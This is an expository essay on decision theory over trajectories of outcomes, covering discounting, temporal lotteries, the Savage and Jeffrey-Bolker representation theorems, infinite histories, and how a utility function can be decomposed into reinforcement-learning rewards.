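Koopmans's axioms avoid this problem but introduce an assumption he did not intend. If a person's preferences satisfy them over all programmes, u must be bounded, so there is a limit to how good or bad one period can be. Bleichrodt and colleagues instead allow smaller domains. The domain must contain every programme in which consumption is eventually constant, and the theorist can add any others whose discounted utility is finite.

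They identify these other programmes by two tests that don't mention utility. The first is that if you prefer a programme to receiving some constant amount for ever, you must still prefer it when we replace everything after a sufficiently late date with that constant amount. The second is that some constant programme must be exactly as good as the one we want to add.

A consumption stream is a trajectory with little detail. It gives the amount a person consumes at each date, but not whether they earned or stole the money.

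### Returns in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward at each step. Its return is the total of those rewards over a trajectory, often with less weight on later ones. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) connects this practice to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory by taking finite trajectories as the outcomes.

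Their main example is a graph in which two paths merge and then divide again. We can build the same graph from the two-day example by making the agent spend the night in between at a particular hotel. Whether the first day was at home or at the sea, the agent wakes up in the same hotel and chooses where to go next. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow the agent to prefer the sea after a day at home and home after a day at the sea, as the variety-lover does. The agent then can't choose well knowing only that it is in the hotel, and in general a policy may have to take the agent's entire past into account.

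Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that von Neumann and Morgenstern applied preferences to entire plays of a game. They add that in many sequential settings the whole trajectory matters, and in some the interaction never ends. For these reasons, they argue, sequential choice in general needs more than the common assumption that a game with a sequence of moves will end and that its final state determines the result.

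They illustrate the first reason with sports. In chess, freestyle swimming and tennis, they say, only the final result matters, while in gymnastics, figure skating and diving, how the athlete performs also matters. Diving is the clearest case because every dive ends with the diver in the water.

Some examples on the other side depend on what we include in the final state. We can't judge a race from a swimmer's final position without the time on the clock. Osborne and Rubinstein discuss a version of chess in which the game is a draw once a position occurs for the third time. The same arrangement of pieces can then end the game or leave it in progress, depending on how often it has occurred, so the final state determines the result only if it includes a record of earlier positions.

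If an interaction never ends, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use the limit of the utility of the first T steps as T grows. This limit may not exist. If the rewards are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, for example, the total keeps switching between 1 and 0. They therefore assume that the limit exists whenever they compare policies over an infinite future.

### What someone else would have done

Even a complete record of everyone's actions can leave out something a player cares about. Perea imagines an argument between you and your friend Barbara. You can stay, leave and slam the door, or leave calmly. If you stay, Barbara will either shout at you or make her point without raising her voice. You might want to slam the door if you believe she would have shouted, and to leave calmly if you believe she wouldn't have.

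If you leave and slam the door, Barbara never gets to act, so the terminal history is the same whatever she would have done. Perea, like Savage, calls outcomes "consequences", and calls the usual practice of identifying them with terminal histories the "realization-based consequence structure". Here that structure contains four consequences, two in which you stay and two in which you leave. We need six to describe your preferences, because each way of leaving has to be split according to what Barbara would have done.

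Sometimes utilities seem to depend on what she would have done when your preferences don't. Perea gives these numbers:

| Your choice | Barbara would shout | Barbara would not shout |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 | 0 |
| Leave and slam the door | 3 | 2 |
| Leave calmly | 5 | 4 |

Whatever you believe about Barbara, adding 1 to every number in the last column raises the expected utility of all three choices by the same amount, so it can't affect which of them you prefer. After this change, slamming the door has utility 3 in both columns and leaving calmly has utility 5 in both, so four consequences are enough after all.

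Suppose the 3 in the original table were a 6. You would then prefer to slam the door if Barbara would shout, by 6 to 5, and to leave calmly if she wouldn't, by 4 to 2. Adding a constant to either column can't remove this difference. Standard game theory excludes such preferences, but Battigalli and Dufwenberg's 2009 theory of "psychological games" allows them.

Perea mainly asks what it means to care only about consequences. On a weak reading, which he calls preference-based consequentialism, your ranking of two strategies depends only on the probabilities of the consequences each could lead to. On a stronger reading, utility-based consequentialism, you also have a utility function over consequences and rank strategies by its expected value. The strong version implies the weak one, but Perea gives an example in which the weak version holds and the strong one doesn't.

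The example is a game with three players, one of whom can't fully observe the others' earlier moves. We study a player with three strategies, A, B and C, against four combinations of the others' strategies. Each cell shows the terminal history, z₁ to z₈, followed by that player's utility in brackets.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | z₁ (−1) | z₃ (0) | z₁ (1) | z₄ (0) |
| B | z₅ (0) | z₂ (0) | z₆ (0) | z₂ (0) |
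| C | z₇ (0) | z₇ (0) | z₈ (0) | z₈ (0) |

No utility function over the terminal histories fits these preferences. In column 1 the player prefers C to A, so z₇ must have a higher utility than z₁. In column 3 the player prefers A to C, so z₁ must have a higher utility than z₈. Therefore z₇ must have a higher utility than z₈. But the player is indifferent between B and C in columns 2 and 4, so z₇ and z₈ must both have the same utility as z₂.

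The player still satisfies the weak version. It requires the same ranking under any two beliefs that give the same probabilities of consequences, and here no two different beliefs do. For example, the chances that A leads to z₃ and to z₄ are the probabilities of columns 2 and 4. The chance that C leads to z₇ is the combined probability of columns 1 and 2, so these three chances determine the probabilities of all four columns. The same is true of the other pairs of strategies.

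The player's strengths of preference don't add up consistently. Going from z₈ to z₇ by way of z₂ involves two steps of size 0, while going by way of z₁ involves two steps of size 1. Perea proves that a player is a utility-based consequentialist about terminal histories exactly when such sums always agree and the player is indifferent between strategies that are certain to lead to the same history. Preference-based consequentialism requires the sums to agree only when we consider two strategies at a time.

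The two versions coincide if the player has only two strategies, if everyone observes all past choices, or if there are only two players and both remember what they have done and learned. Perea's proof assumes that the player's preferences have an expected utility representation and that no strategy is weakly dominated. A strategy is weakly dominated if another is at least as good under every belief and better under some. Perea leaves open whether the result holds without this second assumption. An agent who acts alone and has a perfect memory meets the last of the three conditions if we treat chance as the second player. Perea's counterexample is therefore more of a problem for games with several players than for the solitary agents in most of decision theory.

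### When you learn the result

A trajectory can also leave out when a person learns what will happen. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you spend a week next month at home or at the sea. You can toss it today or on the morning the week begins, and your life until then is the same either way. Each plan gives a probability of ½ to "this month as usual, then the sea" and ½ to "this month as usual, then home". Since the two plans are the same lottery over trajectories of consumption, any utility function over those trajectories gives them the same expected utility.

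Yet you might prefer one plan to the other. Chew and Epstein (1989), in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution of Uncertainty*, describe a PhD student who is about to leave for a prepaid month in France while exam results are pending. Some students would want to know their grade before they go, and others would rather wait until they get back. Chew and Epstein consider neither preference irrational. They expect more students to be indifferent about the timing if they are instead waiting to learn which of two equally attractive universities has offered them a job.

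Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, developed a theory of these preferences. They are preferences over temporal lotteries, which specify both what a person might receive and when each uncertainty is resolved. We define temporal lotteries backwards from the last period, in which a temporal lottery is just an amount of consumption. In any earlier period, it is an amount of consumption and a lottery over the temporal lotteries that could begin in the next period. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (2023) uses this definition, under which consumption in the first period is certain. Chew and Epstein also allow lotteries over temporal lotteries, which we need to represent a coin tossed today.

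Let c be your consumption this month. If you toss the coin today, you face a ½ chance of (c, sea) and a ½ chance of (c, home). If you toss it next month, you face (c, a ½ chance of sea and a ½ chance of home) for certain. These two prospects are different objects, so you can prefer one to the other.

The theory evaluates each toss in two stages. The first stage gives e, the expected utility of whatever uncertainty will remain next month. The second applies a function F(c, e), which is higher when e is higher, and averages the results over anything you will learn today. If the sea has utility 1, home has utility 0, and F(c, e) = e², the early toss is worth ½ × 1² + ½ × 0² = ½. The late toss is worth (½)² = ¼, so you prefer to know now. A late toss would need to give you about a 71 percent chance of the sea to be as good as the early one, since 0.71² is roughly ½. Chew and Epstein measure the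 strength of a preference for early information in a similar way, by comparing the odds of an early coin with those of an equally good late one.

If F(c, e) is the square root of e instead, the early toss is still worth ½ but the late one is worth about 0.71, so you prefer to wait. In general, you prefer early information if the graph of F against e curves upwards, and late information if it curves downwards. If the graph is a straight line, you don't care when you get the information, and a utility function over streams of consumption is enough.

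A preference for learning outcomes earlier or later is separate from the practical value of information. Learning your future salary early can help you decide how much to save, and Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) distinguish this planning value from the purely psychological preference in Kreps and Porteus's theory. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) isolate the psychological part by asking how much you would pay to learn your lifetime consumption now if it were already fixed. *Temporal Risk* reports experiments in which people chose between lotteries that paid out on the same future date but revealed their results either immediately or later.

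Economists are also interested in temporal lotteries because, as Chew and Epstein explain, ordinary expected utility over consumption streams doesn't let us separate how much a person dislikes risk from how willing they are to move consumption between dates. Kreps and Porteus's theory does, and financial economists often use a version of it that Epstein and Zin published in 1989. Its critics object that when its parameters are set to explain share prices, it implies that people would pay absurd amounts for early information.

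*A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (Zhang, 2021) also separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to time, but it uses lotteries over ordinary consumption streams, where the timing of information can't matter. This requires weakening the independence axiom. The need for this separation is therefore not a decisive argument for temporal lotteries, but a model of someone who cares when they learn the result still needs a richer domain than consumption streams.

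Adding the date on which you learn the result to each trajectory is enough for a single fair coin, but not for every coin. With F(c, e) = e², a late toss with probability p of the sea is worth p². If "sea, learned late" and "home, learned late" had fixed utilities, their average would change at a constant rate as p increased, but p² doesn't. So the trajectory would also have to include the probability you gave to the sea while you were waiting. Trajectories of actions or consumption are a common choice of domain but not the most detailed one, since people can also care about what they believed at the time and what others would have done.

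## Do the representation theorems still hold when outcomes are trajectories?

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem holds for trajectories because its proof doesn't depend on what the outcomes are. Savage's theorem is harder to apply. It requires the agent to rank acts that assign outcomes to states of nature in which those outcomes couldn't happen, and there are more of these acts when an outcome's description includes more about how it came about. Jeffrey's theory doesn't require the agent to rank such acts, but an agent's preferences determine less about its beliefs than in Savage's.

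### Why the von Neumann-Morgenstern proof carries over

Take a finite set of outcomes, and suppose the agent isn't indifferent between all of them. Let b be one of the best and w one of the worst. For any outcome x, continuity guarantees that there is a probability u(x) such that x is exactly as good as a lottery that gives b with probability u(x) and w otherwise. Independence lets us replace every outcome in a lottery p with its equivalent mixture of b and w, without making p better or worse. We end up with a lottery between b and w alone, in which the chance of b is

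Σ p(x) · u(x)

By independence again, a higher chance of b is always better. The agent therefore ranks lotteries by this sum, which is their expected utility.

For the person who adds up the days, the best trajectory is SS, the worst is HH, and HS is as good as an even chance of SS or HH. So an even chance of HS or SS is as good as a ¾ chance of SS and a ¼ chance of HH. The argument would be the same if the letters stood for cities or lifetimes.

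Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply the theorem to action-observation histories. In each history, an agent alternately receives an observation and takes an action, each from a finite set. The outcomes are all histories of any finite length. There are infinitely many, but each lottery gives positive probability to only finitely many, so we can prove the theorem for any finite set of histories and then put the resulting utility functions on a common scale. The theorem therefore holds in its original form, with a utility function on histories. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom only to break this function down into Markov rewards.

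### Lotteries the agent will never face

In this framework, the agent's preferences make no reference to its environment, which only limits the histories that can occur. An environment is a rule e that gives the probability of each observation after each possible history. Together with the agent's policy π, it determines the probability of every history of a given length. For two steps,

Pr(o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂) = e(o₁) · π(a₁ | o₁) · e(o₂ | o₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂)

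Completeness applies to every lottery over histories, including those the environment rules out. If a rail strike makes it impossible to leave the sea, nobody can follow the trajectory SH, but the variety-lover must still rank it against the other three trajectories and every gamble among them. Some lotteries couldn't arise in any environment. For example, no environment and policy could produce a lottery with an even chance of a one-step or a two-step history, because after n steps every history has exactly n steps.

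We need these hypothetical comparisons to work out an agent's utilities. Suppose people choose where to spend the first day, and a fair coin decides where they spend the second. Choosing home gives an even chance of HH or HS, and choosing the sea gives an even chance of SH or SS. The variety-lover is indifferent, because either choice gives a ½ chance of one day in each place. Someone who doesn't care where they spend the two days is also indifferent. To distinguish these two people, we have to ask about an option the coin rules out, such as HS for certain.

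This demands a lot of an agent, but it is not contradictory. The variety-lover can easily imagine a world in which the trains are running.

A complete ranking of lotteries over finite histories may leave some policies unranked if the interaction never ends. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the histories it has produced so far are always at least as good. With rewards of 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, a policy's total alternates between 1 and 0, so this rule can't rank it against a policy whose total is always ½. Bowling and colleagues call this one simple way to handle infinite sequences and mention alternatives.

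### Savage's impossible acts

Savage counts every function from states of nature to outcomes as an act, and the agent must rank them all. Suppose you are deciding whether to take an umbrella, and each outcome records what you did and how the weather affected you. The first two rows below are your real options. The third is an act that Savage's theory also requires you to rank.

| Act | Rain | No rain |
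|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | Soaked after leaving the umbrella at home | Dry after leaving the umbrella at home |
| Take the umbrella | Dry under the umbrella | Carried the umbrella for nothing |
| A constant act | Soaked after leaving the umbrella at home | Soaked after leaving the umbrella at home |

The constant act would leave you soaked by rain even on a day without rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, an act that leads to a "miserable wet stroll" whatever the weather, and points out that nobody could perform it even in principle. John Broome uses the term "rectangular field assumption" for the requirement that every function from states to outcomes must count as an act.

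With four outcomes and two states of nature, there are 4² = 16 functions from states to outcomes. Only four of them assign each state of the weather an outcome that could happen in it, and none of those four is constant. The proportion falls quickly as the number of states rises. With ten states and two actions, there are 20 fully detailed outcomes and 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, functions. Only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them assign every state a possible outcome, which is one in ten billion.

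Savage can't leave these acts out because he uses constant acts to define preferences between outcomes, and preferences between bets to define your beliefs. If you would rather bet on rain than on snow for the same prize, you consider rain more likely. This works only if the same prize could follow either event.

Savage cannot avoid the problem by using less detailed outcomes either. As the choice between swimming and reading showed, his third axiom can require outcomes as specific as "swimming in the warm". The theory then includes an act that gives someone a swim in the warm on a cold afternoon. The encyclopedia calls this an internal tension in Savage's framework, because the detail that makes his axioms plausible also makes the rectangular field assumption less plausible.

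*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the more extreme example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. The post proposes that a theory shouldn't make agents rank anything they are certain can't happen. One reader replied that Savage's "states" and "consequences" can be any sets we like, so a modeller could expand them to cover more cases. That helps fit more facts into the model, but it doesn't remove the impossible acts.

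### Making do with two constant acts

Decision theorists disagree about how much this matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, James Joyce and others consider it the main problem with Savage's result. The encyclopedia also cites a 1996 paper in which James Dreier argues that it isn't such an important issue.

The disagreement depends partly on what it takes to have a preference about something impossible. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, return to Savage's omelet example, where one constant act produces a good six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. The cook can probably imagine this, but Savage's theory also requires the cook to take it seriously enough to compare it with ordinary outcomes and give it a utility.

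Gaifman and Liu prove that Savage's theory requires only two constant acts, rather than one for every outcome, provided the agent isn't indifferent between them. The two acts could, for example, yield nothing and $10, since either outcome could occur in any state of nature. We give these outcomes utilities of 0 and 1, then work out the agent's probabilities from its preferences between bets with these two prizes.

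We can then measure the utility of an outcome that occurs only in some states, such as "dry after leaving the umbrella at home", without asking the agent to imagine it happening in the rain. Suppose an act gives the agent this outcome if it doesn't rain and nothing if it does. We look for an event that can happen only on a dry day, such as a random number falling below some threshold on that day, so that the agent would be equally happy with the act or with a bet that pays $10 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If the probability of a dry day is 0.4 and the probability of this event is 0.3, the outcome has a utility of 0.3 / 0.4 = ¾.

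This method gives a utility to every outcome that some act produces with nonzero probability. Gaifman and Liu prove that these utilities represent the agent's preferences between acts with finitely many outcomes. They don't extend the result to acts with infinitely many, but argue that a theory of real decisions doesn't need to cover those.

Their system still includes some acts that aren't real options, because it lets us combine any two acts by using one in some states and the other in the rest. "Take the umbrella if it rains and leave it if it doesn't" counts as an act even for someone who can't see the weather in advance. But each outcome of such an act is possible in the state where it occurs.

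A more serious difficulty arises if the outcomes are complete trajectories. A trajectory that records the weather can't occur both in rain and in sunshine, so if every outcome is this detailed, there are no constant acts. Gaifman and Liu's theorem needs two, so it applies only if we add at least two less specific outcomes, like winning $10, that can happen in any weather.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't have this problem because it has no states of nature. A lottery that is certain to leave you soaked after leaving the umbrella at home is one in which rain is certain.

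### Jeffrey and Bolker's theorem

In Jeffrey's theory, a trajectory is one proposition among many. "Soaked by rain on a dry day" is a contradiction, so the agent doesn't have to rank it. Bolker proved the theory's representation theorem in 1966.

The theorem starts with a set of propositions that we can combine using "and", "or" and "not". The set has to be atomless, which means that we can always split a proposition into more specific ones, for example by adding how a coin lands. The agent's preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must also satisfy two new axioms:

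- Averaging: if A and B can't both be true and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" is worse than A and better than B. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, "A or B" is equally good.
- Impartiality: suppose A and B are equally good and can't both be true. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C" for some C that is incompatible with both and not equally good, then the same holds for every other C that is incompatible with both.

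According to Averaging, a vague piece of news can't be better or worse than every way in which it might be true. Impartiality gives a test of whether two equally good propositions, A and B, are also equally likely. Suppose C is better than both. If A were less likely than B, "A or C" would be better news than "B or C", because it would make C more probable. So if the agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", A and B must be equally likely, and replacing C with another proposition shouldn't change the result. Jeffrey admitted that this axiom "is there because we need it".

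An agent whose preferences satisfy all of these conditions ranks propositions by a desirability function V. There is also a probability function P such that, for any incompatible A and B,

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

This is the same kind of weighted average as in the example of gaining $1,000 by work or theft. If the variety-lover thinks there is a 0.3 chance of SH and a 0.1 chance of SS, and their desirabilities are 1 and 0, then "the first day is at the sea" has a desirability of (0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.4 = 0.75.

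Every proposition in the set can be split further, so none of them describes a complete possible world. For example, "SH" can be split by whether a coin lands heads, and "SH, and the coin lands heads" can be split again by how a second coin lands. We can therefore give desirabilities to trajectories without treating them as complete accounts of what happens.

### Beliefs that preferences leave open

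Bolker's theorem determines P and V less precisely than Savage's theorem determines probabilities and utilities. Suppose the variety-lover thinks spending the two days in different places is as likely as spending them in the same place, each with probability 1/2, and assigns these propositions desirabilities of 1 and −1. We can form other propositions by adding details that don't matter, such as the results of coin tosses. Each includes part of the first possibility, with probability x, and part of the second, with probability y, so its desirability is (x − y) / (x + y).

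Now suppose that the variety-lover instead considers different places three times as likely as the same place, and that the two desirabilities are ⅔ and −2. The parts of each proposition now have probabilities of 1.5x and 0.5y, and its desirability is

(1.5x × ⅔ − 0.5y × 2) / (1.5x + 0.5y) = (x − y) / (1.5x + 0.5y)

Both formulas increase as x grows relative to y, so they rank all the propositions in the same order. Someone who knew all these preferences still couldn't tell whether the variety-lover considers different places more likely than the same place. The preferences also don't determine the relative sizes of the desirabilities. In the first version, spending both days in one place is as bad as variety is good, and in the second it is three times as bad.

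In general, if we give a proposition that is certain to be true a desirability of zero, we can replace P and V with

P′(A) = P(A) · [cV(A) + 1] and V′(A) = aV(A) / [cV(A) + 1]

for any positive a, and any c that keeps cV(A) + 1 positive for every proposition. The example uses a = 1 and c = ½. If desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, only c = 0 meets the condition, and the probabilities are unique. Joyce gets the same uniqueness by starting with the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely, as well as its preferences. He thinks it was a mistake to expect preferences alone to determine beliefs.

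In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, Mongin and Baccelli (2020) doubt Richard Bradley's case for preferring Jeffrey's framework to Savage's, which is that it makes fewer demands on how we describe a decision. They reply that Bolker's set of propositions is so specific that it has essentially only one possible mathematical structure. Savage's theorem also needs infinitely many states, but economists who want a finite set can use Anscombe and Aumann's theorem, whereas the finite versions of Bolker's theorem have no uniqueness result. They also see Joyce's solution as a departure from decision theory's main tradition of deriving beliefs from preferences.

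Their objection about probabilities of zero matters most for trajectories. Suppose A is better than B and B has a probability of zero. The formula then makes "A or B" exactly as good as A, but Averaging requires it to be worse. Every proposition the agent ranks must therefore have a positive probability. If the variety-lover becomes certain of following HS, the other three trajectories drop out of the ranking, and the theory can no longer rank HS above HH. Mongin and Baccelli point out that events with zero probability matter in game theory and in decisions over time, where we often explain a choice by what would have followed a different one.

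Jeffrey's theory therefore removes the contradictory acts but can also exclude trajectories that are possible. Its weak uniqueness is also a problem for economists who want to infer beliefs from choices, but less of one for someone who only wants to know whether an agent can value trajectories consistently.

### Utility without worlds

Some writers see the lack of complete worlds in Jeffrey's theory as an advantage. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, abramdemski (2020) criticises a view he calls "reductive utility", on which a rational agent has a computable utility function that assigns numbers to complete physical descriptions of the universe. If the universe is made of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, this function must detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. abramdemski finds it hard to believe that people have such a function, even approximately, and easier to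 believe that they have expectations about propositions. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent can value propositions about tables and people without first valuing worlds.

In comments on the post, Vanessa Kosoy accepts that agents shouldn't need to know microscopic physics to have preferences, but thinks they can still have utility functions, defined over whatever they care about, such as people. On her view, learning physics gives an agent a more detailed model of how those things behave without changing the domain of its utility function. Demski replies that people switch between ways of describing the world, and that there may be no fixed description on which their values depend. In a later review, Kosoy argues that Jeffrey's theory offers at best a hint of a solution, because it doesn't specify the language of the propositions or how an agent should revise their desirabilities as it learns.

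Kosoy's first reply seems right as far as the representation theorems go. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem applies to any set of outcomes, so an agent can have a utility function over the histories of people without having one over the histories of particles. Demski's argument is mainly a problem for theorists who insist on defining utility over the most detailed domain.

### Infinite trajectories and missing optimal policies

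When trajectories never end, an agent can have a well-defined utility function and still have no best policy. Whether this can happen depends on whether the function is continuous, meaning that for any trajectory and any margin of error, there is a step after which nothing that happens could change the utility by more than that margin. This condition is different from the continuity axiom, which is about lotteries.

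Suppose a day at the sea is worth ½ on the first day, ¼ on the second, and so on, halving each day. The days after the tenth are together worth less than 0.001. This utility function is continuous. Now suppose someone only wants to visit the sea at least once, and assigns a utility of 1 to histories in which they do and 0 to the history in which they stay at home for ever. However long they have been at home, a visit tomorrow would raise the utility from 0 to 1, so this function isn't continuous.

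*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with no optimal policy. At each step, an agent can act or wait. It receives 1 − 1/t if it first acts at step t, and nothing if it never acts.

| First acts at step | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0 |

The agent should act eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. Randomising doesn't help, since an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1, and acting at some later step gives more. An agent that keeps postponing the action for this reason never acts and receives nothing.

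This agent satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Its utilities are all between 0 and 1, and it ranks lotteries over histories by expected utility. A representation theorem guarantees that the agent's ranking is consistent, but a ranking of infinitely many options may have no best option.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy always exists if the utility function is continuous and there are finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. When there is no uncertainty, we can see why by taking a sequence of histories whose utilities approach the highest possible level. Since there are finitely many possible first steps, infinitely many of these histories must share the same one. Infinitely many of those must share the same second step, and so on. The shared steps form a single infinite history, and by continuity its utility equals the limit.

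This construction fails in the example. The histories "act at step 1", "act at step 2" and so on begin with longer and longer waits, so their limit is the history of waiting forever. Their utilities approach 1, but waiting forever has a utility of 0. Discounting would solve the problem. If each step's delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, the best time to act is step 4.

### Should theorists allow discontinuous preferences?

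Demski's other objection to reductive utility is that it rules out preferences like these. In his example, an agent gets a utility of 10 for pushing a button at any time and −10 for never pushing it. A computer that reads the history one step at a time can output 10 as soon as it reads a push. If the agent never pushes the button, the computer can never determine that the utility is −10, because a push could always come later. In general, if a computer can approximate a utility function as closely as we like from finite parts of a history, the function must be continuous.

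An agent that values propositions directly only needs to estimate the probability that it will ever push the button. Suppose it starts with a probability of ½ that it will never do so, ¼ that it will first do so at step 1, ⅛ at step 2, and so on. Its expected utility is then 0. After three steps without a push, the probability that it ever will has fallen to 1/9, and its expected utility is 10 × 1/9 − 10 × 8/9 ≈ −7.8. These calculations are simple, although the utility function itself is uncomputable. Since pushing the button now gives a utility of 10, the agent would do it immediately.

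Kosoy answers that the calculations are easy only because the probabilities are easy to calculate. Suppose somebody picks a computer program at random, and the button gets pushed at step n if the program stops after exactly n steps. We can calculate the probability that the button gets pushed within any given number of steps. But the probability that it ever gets pushed is the probability that a random program eventually stops. This number is called Chaitin's constant, and no algorithm can compute it. So an agent that values propositions can face the same difficulty as one that values complete histories.

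Kosoy also considers discontinuous utility functions strange and poorly motivated, partly because they don't guarantee an optimal policy. Some still have one, as in the button example, where pushing the button at once is optimal. Demski wants to allow as many rational preferences as possible, to avoid excluding any that people actually have. When there is no optimal policy, he suggests trying to limit the loss instead. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent that acts at step 100 gets within 0.01 of the level that no policy can reach.

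### Histories that stop

The domain can also include finite histories. Wyeth and Hutter study a generalised version of AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent that considers every hypothesis a computer could use to predict the agent's observations. Some of these hypotheses stop making predictions after a finite number of steps. If we interpret this as the agent's death, the finite history is an outcome and needs a utility. If we instead interpret it as ignorance about what happens next, every outcome is still an infinite history.

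Different policies can be optimal under the two interpretations. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it there is a ½ chance that the history stops before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 1/2ᵗ. If stopping means death, with no further rewards, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth ⅔.

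Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating a stop in the predictions as ignorance about what comes next, and assuming the worst possible continuation. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so the agent assumes it will receive 1 at every step from then on. The safe policy is still worth 1, but the risky one is now worth 1 + ⅓ = 4/3. The agent should therefore choose the risky action unless histories can end, in which case it should avoid it.

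## When can a utility over trajectories be written as a sum of rewards over states?

We can write any utility function over trajectories as a sum of rewards, as long as the reward for a step may depend on everything that happened before it. Let u(h) be the utility of a finite history h, and let h·t be the same history followed by one more step t. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for t as the change in utility it causes:

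r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

When we add up these rewards, the utilities of the intermediate histories cancel, leaving the utility of the whole trajectory minus that of the empty history, which we can set to zero. Suppose the variety-lover, who wants one day at home and one at the sea, gives both one-day histories a utility of 0. Then spending the second day at the sea earns a reward of 1 after a day at home and 0 after a day at the sea.

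Over thirty days in two places, this construction needs a separate reward for each of more than two billion combinations of a step and its past, and an agent may have to remember its whole history to calculate them. Researchers in reinforcement learning therefore normally use Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms are enough to make the hypothesis true if the signal may depend on the whole history, but preferences must meet a further condition if it has to be Markov.

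### Separability and stationarity

Koopmans studied a version of this condition in 1960, for endless programmes of consumption. In the notation of the HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, a programme C consists of its first entry C₁ and the remainder, ₂C. Two of Koopmans's postulates concern how these parts fit together:

- Separability: how you rank amounts of consumption today doesn't depend on what comes later, and how you rank later programmes doesn't depend on what you consume today.
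- Stationarity: if two programmes have the same first entry, you rank them as you would rank their remainders if those started today.

With continuity and some technical conditions, these give a utility function of the form

U(C) = V(v(C₁), U(₂C))

where v measures the value of one period and V is higher when either of its inputs is higher. The same U appears on both sides, so a person values the rest of the programme exactly as if it were a new programme.

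A person who prefers variety violates separability, because how they rank places to spend the second day depends on where they spent the first.

V doesn't have to be a sum. Koopmans's programmes involve no chance, so only the order of their utilities matters. To get the discounted sum, we need another assumption about trade-offs between periods. Introducing lotteries rules out most of the other forms V could take. Epstein (1983) extended Koopmans's postulates to uncertain programmes, again assuming that preferences are stationary and independent of the past.

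The argument is short. Write t·h for a history that begins with step t and continues with h. Suppose that putting t at the beginning never changes how you rank lotteries over what follows. Then u(t·h) and u(h), considered as functions of h, are both von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions for the same preferences. Two such functions can differ only in their zero point and unit, so there must be a constant r(t) and a positive constant γ(t) such that

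u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

### A discount that depends on the step

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, brought this line of work to reinforcement learning, where a Markov decision process usually has a single discount factor for all steps. Pitis imagines an agent that walks along a cliff for ever. There are three parallel paths, and the agent can drop from one to the next but never climb back. Here is a version of the example with simple numbers:

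| Route | Utility |
|---|---|
| Low path for ever | 100 |
| One step on the middle path, then low for ever | 80 |
| Two steps on the middle path, then low for ever | 70 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 |
| One step on the high path, one on the middle, then low for ever | 70 |
| Two steps on the high path, one on the middle, then low for ever | 60 |
| High path for ever | 50 |

Suppose the discount factor is always γ. Spending an extra step on the middle path turns a route worth 80 into one worth 70, so the reward for staying there must be 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, the reward for staying on the high path must be 60 − 70γ. An agent that stays on either path forever receives that path's staying reward at every step, and the total is the reward divided by 1 − γ. The high path is therefore worth 10 less than the middle path, whatever γ is, but in the table it is worth 50 more.

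The utilities make sense if each path has its own discount. Suppose a step along the middle path has a reward of 0 and multiplies the value of what follows by ⅞. Then a step followed by something worth 80 is worth ⅞ × 80 = 70, and staying on that path forever is worth 0. Suppose a step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a multiplier of ½. Then a step followed by something worth 70 is worth 25 + ½ × 70 = 60, and staying on that path forever is worth 25 / (1 − ½) = 50.

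Pitis doesn't define utility over trajectories. Suppose an agent took a risk and got away with it. Pitis thinks it is unclear whether we should judge its trajectory by what happened or by what could have happened, including how the agent would have coped if things had gone wrong. Pitis therefore uses "prospects", each consisting of a state at a time and a policy to follow from there. Given preferences over lotteries on prospects, and some further axioms, the utility of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π is

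U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

where s′ is the next state, E is the expected value, and R and Γ are the reward and multiplier for that state and action. The main further axiom is dynamic consistency, which requires the agent to rank its future policies in the same way just before and just after it acts. Pitis also assumes that preferences over prospects don't depend on the date or on the history.

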